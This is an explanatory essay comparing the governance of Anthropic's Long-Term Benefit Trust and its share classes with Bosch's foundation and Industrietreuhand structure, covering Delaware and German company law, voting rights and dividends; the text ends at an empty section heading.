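# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust compared with the Bosch voting-trust model

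## What it means to separate votes from ownership

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) has seats for five trustees, who elect a majority of the board of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude artificial intelligence models. The trustees own no part of the company. At the German engineering group Robert Bosch GmbH, a small partnership called Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG casts most of the votes, while a charity called the Robert Bosch Stiftung owns most of the capital. In both companies, people with little or no claim on the profits have a large say in who runs the business.

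Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market in November 2026. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that it was on course to become the most valuable public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Anyone can now buy shares in Anthropic, but buying them does not bring control of the company.

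### A company of 100 shares

An ordinary share carries the right to vote on directors and other company matters, along with economic rights to dividends and to the proceeds of a sale or liquidation. In Delaware, where Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated, each share has one vote by default. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders*, a company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) can give a share more votes or fewer.

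Suppose a company has 100 shares and five directors. A founder owns 60 shares and outside investors own 40. When the company pays $1,000 in dividends, the founder gets $600 and the investors get $400. At the annual election, the founder can use the 60 votes to fill all five seats, because each seat goes to the candidate with the most votes. Anyone who buys the founder's shares gets both the right to 60% of future dividends and the power to elect the board.

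Now the stockholders amend the charter to create one special share. It pays no dividend and would bring nothing in a sale, but its holder elects three of the five directors. The holders of the 100 ordinary shares still split the whole $1,000 and elect the other two directors. If the founder sells, the buyer gets 60 percent of the money and two board seats, but the holder of the special share still elects the majority. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the listing, explains that the Trust's Class T share works on this principle.

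The charter could instead give the special share 50.1 percent of the votes on every question put to the stockholders in general. Against 100 ordinary votes, the special share would have about 100.4. If the company later issued another 100 ordinary shares, it would have about 200.8, so new investors could never outvote it. Anthropic also has a share of this kind, the Class F share, which belongs to the Founder LLC, a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own.

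Bosch is closer to a different method, in which the owner of 90 of the 100 shares keeps the dividends but gives up the votes, and a separate body with no claim on the dividends casts those votes.

The holder's power depends on how votes are separated from ownership. A share that only elects directors lets its holder replace those directors, but carries no vote on a merger put to the stockholders. Someone who holds most of the general votes can vote on the merger.

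Unequal voting rights have become common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Large investors have fought the practice for years. Usually, though, the founders who hold the extra votes also own many shares. The Trust and the Industrietreuhand are a much rarer kind of holder because they control votes with little or no economic stake.

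### Why founders do it

One motive for separating votes from ownership is independence, because a rival that cannot buy the votes cannot take over the company. Founders can also give away their wealth without losing control. Lichtenberg points out that under the Class F share, Anthropic's co-founders could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep their say over the controlling vote. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent.

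Founders may also want to hold a company to a mission that its investors might prefer to drop. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it based its argument on externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain over what a company does to it. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares, so directors have an incentive to serve the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic expected the externalities of AI to be unusually large, from national security risks to economic disruption, and wanted a majority of its directors to answer to someone besides investors. It did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

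This is the company's account of its own design. It is a reasonable case for letting somebody other than investors choose directors, but a weaker one for any particular group of trustees, since the public has no part in choosing them either.

According to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution*, the Bosch foundation does not engage in corporate activity because it is a charitable institution, so the votes on its shares went to the Industrietreuhand. Hans L. Merkle, then head of Bosch, argued in 1972 that this lets the foundation work for the common good without putting the company's business practices in question. German charities also have a tax reason to stay out of management, because the tax authorities can treat a shareholding as a taxable business if the charity has a decisive influence on how the company is run.

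### The objection, and the reply

Many investors and lawyers distrust separating votes from ownership because people with no money at stake may control a company badly. In the 100-share company, a decision that destroys $1 million of value costs the owner of 60 shares $600,000 and the holder of the special share nothing. That holder can be careless, indulge a pet project, or side with the most agreeable managers without losing any money.

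A Delaware lawsuit from the 1960s shows how votes can be separated from ownership. Two families, the Cohens and the Lehrmans, controlled the supermarket company Giant Food, and each elected two of its four directors. To avoid deadlock, in 1949 they created a single share that had a par value of $10, paid no dividends, and let its holder elect a fifth director. The company's lawyer, Joseph Danzansky, received the share and elected himself. No deadlock arose for more than fourteen years. In October 1964, Danzansky voted the share in favor of a fifteen-year employment contract for himself, at $67,600 a year plus stock options. The board made him president by three votes to two, with both Lehrman directors against.

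Jacob Lehrman sued, arguing among other things that a share with votes and no real financial interest offended public policy. The Supreme Court of Delaware disagreed in *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966). It reasoned that because Delaware's statute expressly allows stock without votes, it would be inconsistent to forbid stock with nothing but votes. The decision established that such a share is lawful, but that doesn't mean its holder will govern well, and the court did not rule on Danzansky's conduct.

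Defenders of the split reply that trustees who own no shares have nothing to gain from betraying the company's purpose, because they do not get richer when it rushes out a product or sells itself to the highest bidder. Oregon State Bar's *2019 Or L Ch 162 report and law Stewardship Trusts* (2025), on a state law for businesses of this type, also argues that decision-makers who do not profit directly can consider the company's long-term health, its employees and others. When the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors.

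The Giant Food affair shows a gap in this reply. Danzansky's share paid him nothing, but he still used it to get a salary. A vote-holder may want a job, a fee, or influence. Even a trustee who wants none of these has no financial reason to work hard. The reply is therefore incomplete without rules on what trustees may receive and who can remove a bad one.

Stock market returns do not settle the dispute. By Ritter's count, technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, but founders with large holdings typically controlled these companies. Research on foundation-owned companies is more relevant.

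### The legal forms

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines this as a for-profit company whose board must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

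The duty is fairly loose. Directors owe no duty to any member of the public on account of that benefit. They also satisfy their duty to balance these interests if their decision is informed and disinterested, and at least some people of sound judgment would approve it.

*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the court's first ruling on these duties, issued in July 2026. A private company had raised money through convertible debt that would increase two investors' stake from about 25 percent of its stock to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation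 must balance all the interests even when they sell control, and he dismissed the claims. If courts give directors this much discretion, the power to elect them matters a great deal.

The Trust is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has an aim but no beneficiaries, so it is not obvious who could go to court. English judges considered such trusts invalid for that reason. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* discusses *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts*, in which the court struck down a trust meant, among other things, to preserve the independence of newspapers, partly because nobody could enforce it.

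Delaware dealt with the problem by statute. The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) makes a purpose trust valid without a beneficiary. The trust's terms can appoint someone to enforce it, and if there is no such person, the Court of Chancery appoints one. According to the official summary of Delaware General Assembly's *HB 103* (2025), legislators have since called this person the "enforcer" and allowed a trust's founding document to give the enforcer or some other person the exclusive right to sue.

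Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough can enforce the Trust, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the Trust. They do not mention any such right for the general public, though the Trust's purpose includes the long-term benefit of humanity.

Robert Bosch GmbH is a *Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung*, a German private limited company. Its shares do not trade on an exchange, a notary must record any transfer, and the articles of association can distribute votes differently from capital. Shareholders of a GmbH can generally give its managing directors binding instructions, whereas Delaware law leaves management to the board unless the charter provides otherwise. A majority of the votes can therefore give more direct control over management in a GmbH than in a Delaware corporation.

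The Industrietreuhand is a *Kommanditgesellschaft* (KG), or limited partnership. It must have at least one general partner, who is liable for all its debts, while the limited partners risk only a fixed sum. A partnership agreement governs who may join, so the form suits a small group that wants to control its own membership.

The Robert Bosch Stiftung is legally a charitable limited liability company (GmbH), although *Stiftung* means foundation. Like any other GmbH, it has shareholders, and the tax office checks that it keeps to its charitable purposes. A German foundation in the strict sense has no owners, and a state authority supervises it.

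### What "voting trust" means

In American law, a voting trust is usually an arrangement in which stockholders deposit their shares with a trustee, who becomes the registered holder and votes the whole block on their behalf for as long as their agreement provides. The depositors remain the beneficial owners, and in Delaware they can still inspect the company's records as stockholders. Families and groups of investors use voting trusts to keep a block of votes together.

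Lehrman argued mainly that the special share at Giant Food was in substance a voting trust. Delaware then limited voting trusts to ten years (the present statute has no such limit), so the share would have been illegal if Lehrman was right. The Supreme Court of Delaware applied three tests for a voting trust: it separates the votes of stock from the other attributes of ownership, it does so irrevocably for a definite period, and its principal purpose is to acquire voting control. The court held that the share failed the first test and did not consider the other two. The new share had diluted each family's votes, but each family could still vote all its own stock as it pleased.

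By that reasoning, the Trust is not a voting trust either. No stockholder deposited shares with it. Anthropic created the Class T share in its charter and issued it to the Trust, whose trustees serve a purpose rather than a group of depositors. The parallel is limited because Danzansky's share had the stockholders' unanimous consent and elected only one director in five, while the Class T share elects a majority, although the judges did not base their answer on the number of seats.

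It is harder to say whether the Industrietreuhand is a voting trust. It received the votes that once belonged to the foundation's shares, which looks very like the separation that the Delaware judges had in mind. But the foundation kept the shares and collects its dividends directly, whereas an American depositor would have transferred the stock to the trustee. The Industrietreuhand also does not vote as the foundation's agent, because the transfer was meant to keep the charity out of the business. The word "trust" comes largely from translation, since *Treuhand* means trusteeship and the foundation's own English page calls the partnership a trust.

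"Voting-trust model", when applied to Bosch and Anthropic, more loosely means a lasting arrangement in which a vote-holder exercises control to serve a purpose while others own the economic value.

### The two companies in outline

The Industrietreuhand has about 93 percent of the votes in Bosch, while the Trust shares power over Anthropic with the co-founders and other employees. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the Trust had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors shortly before the listing, though one of those four seats was vacant. The listing gave the co-founders 50.1 percent of the general vote and created Class E shares, which let other employees vote on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

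| | Anthropic | Bosch |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Delaware public benefit corporation, on the stock market since November 2026 | German GmbH, with no shares on the stock market |
| Vote-holder | The Trust, a purpose trust | The Industrietreuhand, a limited partnership |
| Its votes | Election and removal of a majority of the board; no general stockholder vote | About 93 percent of shareholder votes |
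| Economic rights | Class A and Class N stockholders, among them the co-founders, public investors and business partners | The Robert Bosch Stiftung, with about 94 percent of the capital, and a few other shareholders |
| Other voters | The Founder LLC, with 50.1 percent of the general vote; Class A stockholders; employees on limited matters | Minority shareholders; employees, who elect part of the supervisory board |
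| Stated reason for the split | To balance profit with a public mission | To keep charity and business apart |

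## How Bosch divides votes, dividends and management

Robert Bosch founded the company in Stuttgart in 1886. He left a small group of men he trusted to decide who should control it after his death, and they took about twenty years to do so.

### The will and the executors

The founder began planning early to prevent disputes over the succession, according to a special issue of the company's history magazine (Bosch, 2012). In 1917 he turned the firm into a stock corporation and sold shares to its directors. This did not work in the long run, so he bought the shares back and in 1937 made the company a GmbH. He had once expected his elder son to succeed him. But the son, who had multiple sclerosis, had to give up his apprenticeship at the firm in 1910 and died in 1921, according to the magazine's German edition.

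In the year of his son's death, Bosch founded an asset management company, Vermögensverwaltung Bosch GmbH, which later became the Robert Bosch Stiftung. According to *Die Unternehmensverfassung des Hauses Bosch als Grundmodell der Doppelstiftung* (Kögel and Berg, 2011), he made seven trusted men its shareholders. He avoided a foundation in the strict legal sense because he did not want a state authority supervising his life's work. Kögel is a lawyer and Berg was then a managing director of the Robert Bosch Stiftung, so they know the structure well but are not neutral.

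When Bosch drew up his will in 1938, he wanted the company to remain "financially independent, autonomous, and able to take appropriate action" for as many generations as possible. He also wanted his descendants to keep a lasting tie to it and part of the profits to go to charity. These wishes conflict to some degree, because heirs and charities both need dividends, while a company must keep most of its earnings to avoid depending on outside capital.

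According to stewards.gr's *Bosch*, the will outlined three possible ownership structures. It left the choice to seven executors, the same men Bosch had made shareholders of the asset management company. They had thirty years to find a structure that served both his business and his charitable aims, and they had detailed guidelines he had written in 1935. Their chairman, Hans Walz, had joined the company in 1912 as Bosch's private secretary and risen to run it.

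Bosch died on March 12, 1942. His executors first had to get the company through the war and rebuild it, and they carried out their plan only between 1962 and 1964. The asset management company already owned 22.5 percent of Robert Bosch GmbH. It then bought most of the heirs' shares, raising its stake to about 86 percent, and rewrote its articles to qualify as a charity. The family kept about 8 percent. The asset management company took the name Robert Bosch Stiftung in 1969.

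According to the stewards.gr profile, the foundation paid the market rate for the shares, but Kögel and Berg call the price moderate and add that the heirs put most of the money into charitable foundations of their own. Kögel and Berg are the more reliable source because Berg helped run the institution that had bought the shares. If they are right, the structure began with a large gift from the family, and a founder whose heirs wanted full value could not easily copy it.

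### Why the foundation gave up its votes

When the charity bought the shares, it gave up the right to vote them. The executors set up a separate company, Robert Bosch Industriebeteiligung GmbH, to exercise control. This was the forerunner of today's Industrietreuhand.

Tax was one reason. At the time, the German authorities would have taxed the foundation's dividends from Bosch if it had held more than 25 percent of the company's votes.

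The spending rules for charities gave the foundation another reason to give up its votes. German charities generally had to spend their income within two years, while an industrial company needs to build up reserves for factories and research. If a charity controls the company, these requirements conflict whenever it decides how much profit to pay out. Kögel and Berg argue that a charity with no say over the payout does not endanger its tax status when the company retains most of its profit. Giving up the votes therefore also protected the company's ability to keep its earnings.

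The official explanation for the split is that it separates business from philanthropy. Kögel and Berg are not quite consistent about how much this mattered. In their history of the settlement, they describe the tax rule as decisive. Later, when they answer critics who see such splits as an abuse of tax law, they write that the executors acted chiefly to keep economic and philanthropic aims apart. The executors may well have had both motives, but the second account is also more useful for defending the split to the tax office.

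The split also makes the company very hard to buy. A buyer would need both the foundation's enormous stake and the Industrietreuhand's influence, because hardly anyone would pay for a stake that size without influence, or for influence without a return.

### Who has the capital and who has the votes

Until 2020 the Bosch family was the only shareholder with a substantial share of both the capital and the votes. Kögel and Berg put its stake at 7.36 percent of the capital and 6.83 percent of the votes, so its voting power was nearly proportional to its capital.

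The family then gave away nearly all of its capital. The Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020) describes a plan to transfer about 5.4 percentage points to ERBO II GmbH, a nonprofit company the family had founded, and about 2 points to the Gänsheide-Stiftung, a fund the Robert Bosch Stiftung administers. The family kept 0.001 percent of the capital, which carries about 7 percent of the votes.

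The table combines these figures with the current ones in Bosch's *Corporate profile 2026* (2026). The last column shows each shareholder's share of votes divided by its share of capital. By default, each euro of capital in a GmbH carries one vote, so every shareholder would have a ratio of one.

| Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes | Votes divided by capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Bosch Stiftung, including the Gänsheide-Stiftung | about 94% | none | 0 |
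| ERBO II GmbH | about 5.4% | none | 0 |
| Robert Bosch GmbH (its own shares) | about 0.6% | none | 0 |
| Industrietreuhand | 0.01% | about 93% | about 9,300 |
| Bosch family | 0.001% | about 7% | about 7,000 |

Kögel and Berg give the nominal value of the Industrietreuhand's share as €120,000, which implies a total share capital of about €1.2 billion and a nominal value of about €12,000 for the family's remaining stake. Shares with a combined nominal value of roughly €132,000 thus carry all the votes in a group that had sales of €91 billion in 2025. The family's ratio of votes to capital is only approximate, because a small rounding in "0.001 percent" would change it by thousands, so the figures do not show whether the family or the Industrietreuhand has more votes per euro.

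Before the 2020 transfer, the family was the only voting shareholder with its own money at stake. Now the family, like the Industrietreuhand, holds votes but has almost no economic interest of its own. The objection that people with no money at stake may control a company badly therefore applies to all the votes at Bosch.

Robert Bosch Stiftung directly owns 91.993 percent of the capital, according to its audited accounts, *Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht 31. Dezember 2025*. The Gänsheide-Stiftung's shares should account for the difference between this and the foundation's figure of 94 percent. Yet in 2025 it received only about €541,000 in dividends, or 0.3 percent of the €186 million that Bosch paid out for 2024. Either it owns less than the planned 2 percent, or its shares earn a smaller dividend than the foundation's.

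Dividends are not exactly proportional to capital holdings. The foundation received €166 million in dividends in 2025, about 89 percent of the total. Kögel and Berg mention that the company's articles of association gave the family a preferential dividend. If that preference passed to ERBO II along with the shares, it would explain why the foundation gets a smaller share of the dividends than of the capital.

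### How the votes left the foundation's shares

Bosch and the foundation, Robert Bosch Stiftung, often describe the settlement as a transfer of votes. Bosch does so in its magazine, and the foundation writes in a single sentence on a page about the founder that the charity waived its votes and that they were transferred.

A literal transfer of voting rights would break a basic rule of German company law, the *Abspaltungsverbot*, or ban on splitting off. Shareholders cannot keep a share and permanently give its vote to someone else, because the vote is part of membership in the company. They can appoint a proxy, but the proxy votes on their behalf and they can withdraw the authority.

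A GmbH can achieve almost the same result by giving one share thousands of votes per euro and another none in its articles. Kögel and Berg trace the acceptance of nonvoting GmbH shares to a July 1954 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, ten years before the executors completed their plan.

Bosch allocated votes through the company's articles of association, without moving any from one shareholder to another. The foundation's accounts describe its shares as nonvoting under section 15 of articles dated April 22, 1998. These are evidently the articles of Robert Bosch GmbH, since section 15 of the foundation's own articles deals with reserves. The Industrietreuhand owns the share with a nominal value of €120,000. According to Kögel and Berg, that share has 93.17 percent of the votes under the company's articles.

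The Industrietreuhand is a partnership of ten people, and the partnership itself owns the voting share. Some outside descriptions get this wrong, including one by stewards.gr, which says that ten "steward-owners" hold 93 percent of the voting shares. Each limited partner had paid in €6,000 when Kögel and Berg wrote. A partner who leaves takes no votes with them, and the remaining partners choose a successor.

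The foundation did not lend its votes, so it has none to reclaim. It could regain a vote only through a change to the articles, on which the Industrietreuhand would cast 93 percent of the votes. This makes Bosch more like Anthropic than like an American voting trust, since in both companies the vote-holder's power comes from a share of its own.

The executors could hardly have built this structure if Robert Bosch had not given up the stock corporation form in 1937, whatever his reasons. A German stock corporation may issue nonvoting preference shares only up to half of its share capital, whereas at Bosch, shares without a usable vote make up more than 99.9 percent of the capital.

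### What the votes decide

Bosch's annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2021*, says the Industrietreuhand exercises the "entrepreneurial" function of a shareholder. That function is broad in a GmbH, where shareholders decide most questions by a simple majority of the votes cast and the most serious ones by three-quarters. With 93 percent of the votes, the Industrietreuhand can meet either threshold without the family's 7 percent.

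Each year Bosch's managers propose how much of the profit to distribute, the supervisory board examines the proposal, and the shareholders decide by vote. The foundation depends on the dividend but has no vote. In 2024 the group earned €1.33 billion after tax and the dividend was €186 million, or 14 percent of that profit, up from about 6 percent in 2023.

Critics of such structures complain that the charity gets very little from its fortune, and Bosch's figures give them some support. The group's equity at the end of 2024 was about €50 billion, and the foundation's direct stake corresponded to about €46 billion of that. Its dividend of €166 million was less than 0.4 percent of the stake's book value. Kögel and Berg reply that the law sets no minimum payout. They regard 5 to 10 percent of profit as unobjectionable, particularly if the founder wanted the company to retain its earnings, as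 Robert Bosch plainly did.

The foundation does get steady dividends in return. In 2009 the group made an operating loss of €1.2 billion, but it drew on reserves to pay the foundation €66.9 million, slightly more than the year before. Similarly, operating profit fell from €3.1 billion in 2024 to €1.8 billion in 2025, yet the dividend for 2025 rose to €258 million, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung. A vote-holder that gains almost nothing from a dividend can evidently be generous as well as stingy. If the Industrietreuhand's share ranks equally with the others, its part of the €186 million was less than €20,000.

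The Industrietreuhand also has enough votes to change the articles, which requires three-quarters of the votes cast. The articles contain the rules on nonvoting shares, the extra votes and the restrictions on selling shares, so the Industrietreuhand could rewrite much of the structure that gives it power. But German courts protect the core of a shareholder's membership even if the shares are nonvoting, so it could not simply vote to confiscate the foundation's stake or cancel the foundation's right to profits.

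An outsider has no obvious way to buy into the company, and a sale would require the Industrietreuhand and the foundation to cooperate. The Industrietreuhand can vote for a merger or for the sale of a large business, but it cannot sell the foundation's shares. The foundation needs shareholder approval to sell enough shares to lose its majority of the capital. When Kögel and Berg wrote, the other shareholders and the company also had a right of first refusal over the family's shares, at a price set by the articles.

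The Industrietreuhand's majority also lets it instruct the managing directors, a power Delaware stockholders normally lack. It could order them to abandon an acquisition or keep a factory open. But it may seldom need to give a formal order, because its partners sit on the supervisory board and two of them run the company.

Bosch's *Ambitions*, the annual report for 2024, lists Stefan Hartung, the chairman of the board of management, and his deputy, Christian Fischer, among the Industrietreuhand's eight limited partners. Two of the ten people who control the shareholder vote are therefore also managers whom that vote is supposed to keep in check, so Bosch separates votes from management less cleanly than it separates votes from dividends.

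Bosch says the foundation has no influence on the group's strategy. It has none as a shareholder, but two of its eight trustees, Christof Bosch and Matthias Madelung, were also listed as supervisory board members in the 2024 report. Christof Bosch, a grandson of the founder and the family's spokesman, is also a partner in the Industrietreuhand. Kögel and Berg advise charities to avoid having the same people form a majority in both the charity and its company, and the overlap at Bosch is well below that level.

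### Employees and the casting vote

The Industrietreuhand elects only half of the supervisory board. Employees elect the other half, as Germany's Codetermination Act of 1976 requires for companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany. In the largest companies, including Bosch, the board has twenty members.

This board appoints and dismisses the managing directors. In a smaller GmbH the shareholders would do that themselves, so codetermination moves one of an owner's most important powers from the Industrietreuhand to a body on which employees have ten seats. The board also supervises the managers and must approve certain major decisions. In 2024, for example, it held extra meetings on the largest acquisition in Bosch's history and approved it, an $8 billion purchase of the heating and air-conditioning business of Johnson Controls and Hitachi.

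According to the 2024 report, six of the ten employee representatives came from works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff at German workplaces, and three were officials of the metalworkers' union IG Metall. The tenth chaired the committee that represents the group's senior executives. The law reserves a seat on the employee side for senior executives, whose interests can be closer to management's than to factory workers'.

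Seven of the ten shareholder representatives on the supervisory board were partners in the Industrietreuhand, compared with the five Kögel and Berg counted in 2011. One of the seven, the pollster Renate Köcher, left both bodies in March 2025. Bosch named Martina Merz to succeed her on the supervisory board and someone else to succeed her in the partnership, so the number of partners on the board fell to six. The Industrietreuhand, which holds the votes, still fills most of the shareholder seats with its own partners.

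An even split could produce deadlock, which the law resolves in the shareholders' favor. If a vote is tied, the board can vote again on the same question, and if the second vote is also tied, the chair has two votes. A candidate for chair needs two-thirds of the board's votes, but if nobody gets that many, the shareholder representatives choose the chair and the employee representatives choose the deputy. Bosch's chair is Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, one of the Industrietreuhand's two general partners and a former deputy chairman of the board of management. His deputy in the 2024 report, Frank Sell, came from the works council.

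Suppose the ten shareholder representatives want to appoint a new managing director and all ten employee representatives object. The candidate needs two-thirds of the board's votes in the first ballot and gets only half. A small mediation committee, with equal numbers from both sides, then looks for a compromise. If it finds none, the next ballot requires only a simple majority, but ten votes out of twenty are still not enough. In the last ballot the chair has two votes, and the candidate wins by eleven to ten.

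United employee representatives can therefore delay an appointment, force the shareholder side to explain itself and make the dispute public, but they cannot win unless at least one shareholder representative breaks with the others. They still have real bargaining power, because a chair who regularly used the second vote would have to run a company of more than 400,000 people against the open opposition of its workforce.

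The employees' influence also stops at the supervisory board, since they elect none of the partners in the Industrietreuhand. Kögel and Berg present this as an advantage. They argue that a supervisory board usually cannot replace a strong founder, especially when employees elect part of it, and recommend placing entrepreneurial leadership in a separate body without codetermination. At Bosch, that body sets the dividend and controls the articles. It can also overrule the supervisory board on some business decisions, because if the board does not approve a transaction, managers can ask the shareholders to approve it instead.

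## What Anthropic's Class T share can and cannot decide

The Trust's single Class T share lets it vote only to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, so the trustees have to get whatever else they want from the company through those four. Bosch's Industrietreuhand, by contrast, votes on nearly everything that shareholders decide, from the dividend to the articles of association.

### Electing and removing directors

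Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on October 26, 2026, states that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors". One exception gives employees a say over one of the four seats. The Class T share has no other vote on matters that go to stockholders as a whole, and no economic rights. According to Lichtenberg, it has no expiration date.

The power to remove directors matters as much as the power to elect them, because the trustees cannot tell a sitting director how to vote. A Class T director owes the same duties as any other director and must balance the same interests. If the trustees object to a director's actions, they can argue with the director and, if that fails, elect a replacement.

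Delaware's default rules make it fairly easy for the trustees to replace the directors they elect. Where one class of stock elects a director, only that class votes on removing the director without cause. Unless the charter forbids it, someone who holds the whole class can also act by signing a written consent, without waiting for the annual meeting. In principle, the trustees could replace several directors in an afternoon, but they would still need qualified people willing to join the board during a dispute.

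The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic explicitly says so in the October filing (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees choose most of the directors, the directors oversee the executives, and the executives and their staff decide how to train, price and release Claude. A trustee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release cannot stop the release, but a majority of the board can.

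The distance between vote and decision is shorter at Bosch, where most of the Industrietreuhand's partners sit on the supervisory board or run the company. Anthropic's trustees and directors are separate groups of people. The Trust's influence on safety depends heavily on two of its directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who made up the board's safety and risk committee in October, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

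Four seats out of seven is also the narrowest possible majority. If one Class T director sides with the other three directors, the remaining Class T directors lose four to three. An empty seat weakens the Trust's position nearly as much. One of the four was vacant in early October 2026, after Jay Kreps had resigned in May, which left three Class T directors and three others. Under the charter then in force, as loops describes it, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie as long as he sat on the board and had no conflict of interest. A tie therefore favored the management that the board oversees, whereas at Bosch the chair's casting vote makes a tie favor the vote-holder.

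### Advance notice and advice

Anthropic's pre-listing charter also required the company to notify the Trust before certain actions. Loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. The notice was probably meant to give the trustees time to act through their directors.

The trustees' right to advance notice does not let them veto a plan. If Anthropic's executives agreed to hand a powerful model to another company, the trustees would hear of the plan before it took effect. They could advise against it and urge the Class T directors to bring it before the board. If those directors supported the transfer, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could vote it down. These steps take time, so the right is much more useful with a month's notice than with two days'.

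The trust agreement and a "Voting Agreement" to which the Trust appears to be a party may also limit what the Trust does with its share. Neither document was public in early October. Loops points out that the Voting Agreement could oblige the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways, and argues that Anthropic should publish both documents. If there were such an obligation, the trustees would have less power in practice than the charter gives the Trust.

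The trustees also advise the company. Executives can ignore this advice without breaking any rule, but the trustees, unlike most advisers, can dismiss directors to whom those executives answer.

### The listing and the five share classes

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The offering was 980 million shares, of which Anthropic sold about 956 million and existing holders sold the rest (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). The underwriting banks had an option on up to 147 million more. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which is based on the final prospectus, puts the total at nearly $120 billion, including those shares and a private sale to business partners.

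The founders' Class F share was the first to give Anthropic's leaders extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The company asked its shareholders to approve the change in September, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
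|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share; together, 49.9 percent of the general vote | Full |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F (one share) | The Founder LLC | 50.1 percent of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
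| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Amazon and Google, two of the largest owners, have no general vote because they hold Class N stock. Zinner reports that the final prospectus gives Amazon 14.6 percent of the stock and Google 13.4 percent, before the underwriters' extra shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes filing exhibits that cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent. That is below the prospectus figure, so the cap presumably uses a different measure of the stake.

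The private sale raised $26 billion from seven buyers: Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. They also received only Class N shares. Google paid about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. Five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

The Public Benefit Fund is Anthropic's closest equivalent to the Robert Bosch Stiftung, since it owns stock, has no general vote and exists to give money away, but it holds a far smaller share of its company. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into the fund, about 5 percent of the company, while Vonk gives 6.5 percent. The press estimated Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion at the offering price, which implies some 18 billion shares. On that count, 846.8 million shares are 4.7 percent of the company, so the lower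 figure fits better unless the fund received more stock before the listing. At $83 each, the shares were worth about $70 billion.

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Suppose a company has 65 Class A shares and 35 Class N shares. The Founder LLC has 50.1 percent of the general vote, and the Class A shares split the other 49.9 percent, so an investor with ten Class A shares has about 7.7 percent. If a business partner then sells 15 Class N shares to outsiders, there are 80 Class A shares, and the investor's share of the vote falls to about 6.2 percent. The Founder LLC still has 50.1 percent, so conversion can dilute everyone else's votes without reducing the founders' share.

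Large suppliers have other ways to influence Anthropic. Broadcom provides computing equipment and offers financing to help pay the rent on it, through notes that Rijo puts at $42 billion with 9 percent interest. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner describes contracts that set the conditions for drawing on financing and the consequences of unpaid rent. He counts roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Zinner also notes that these rights do not prove that any supplier has pressured Anthropic. Still, the Class T share does not directly protect Anthropic against a creditor. Bosch limits its need for outside money by keeping most of its earnings, while Anthropic depends on its suppliers for chips and money, even though it has kept votes from them.

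### Four seats and 50.1 percent

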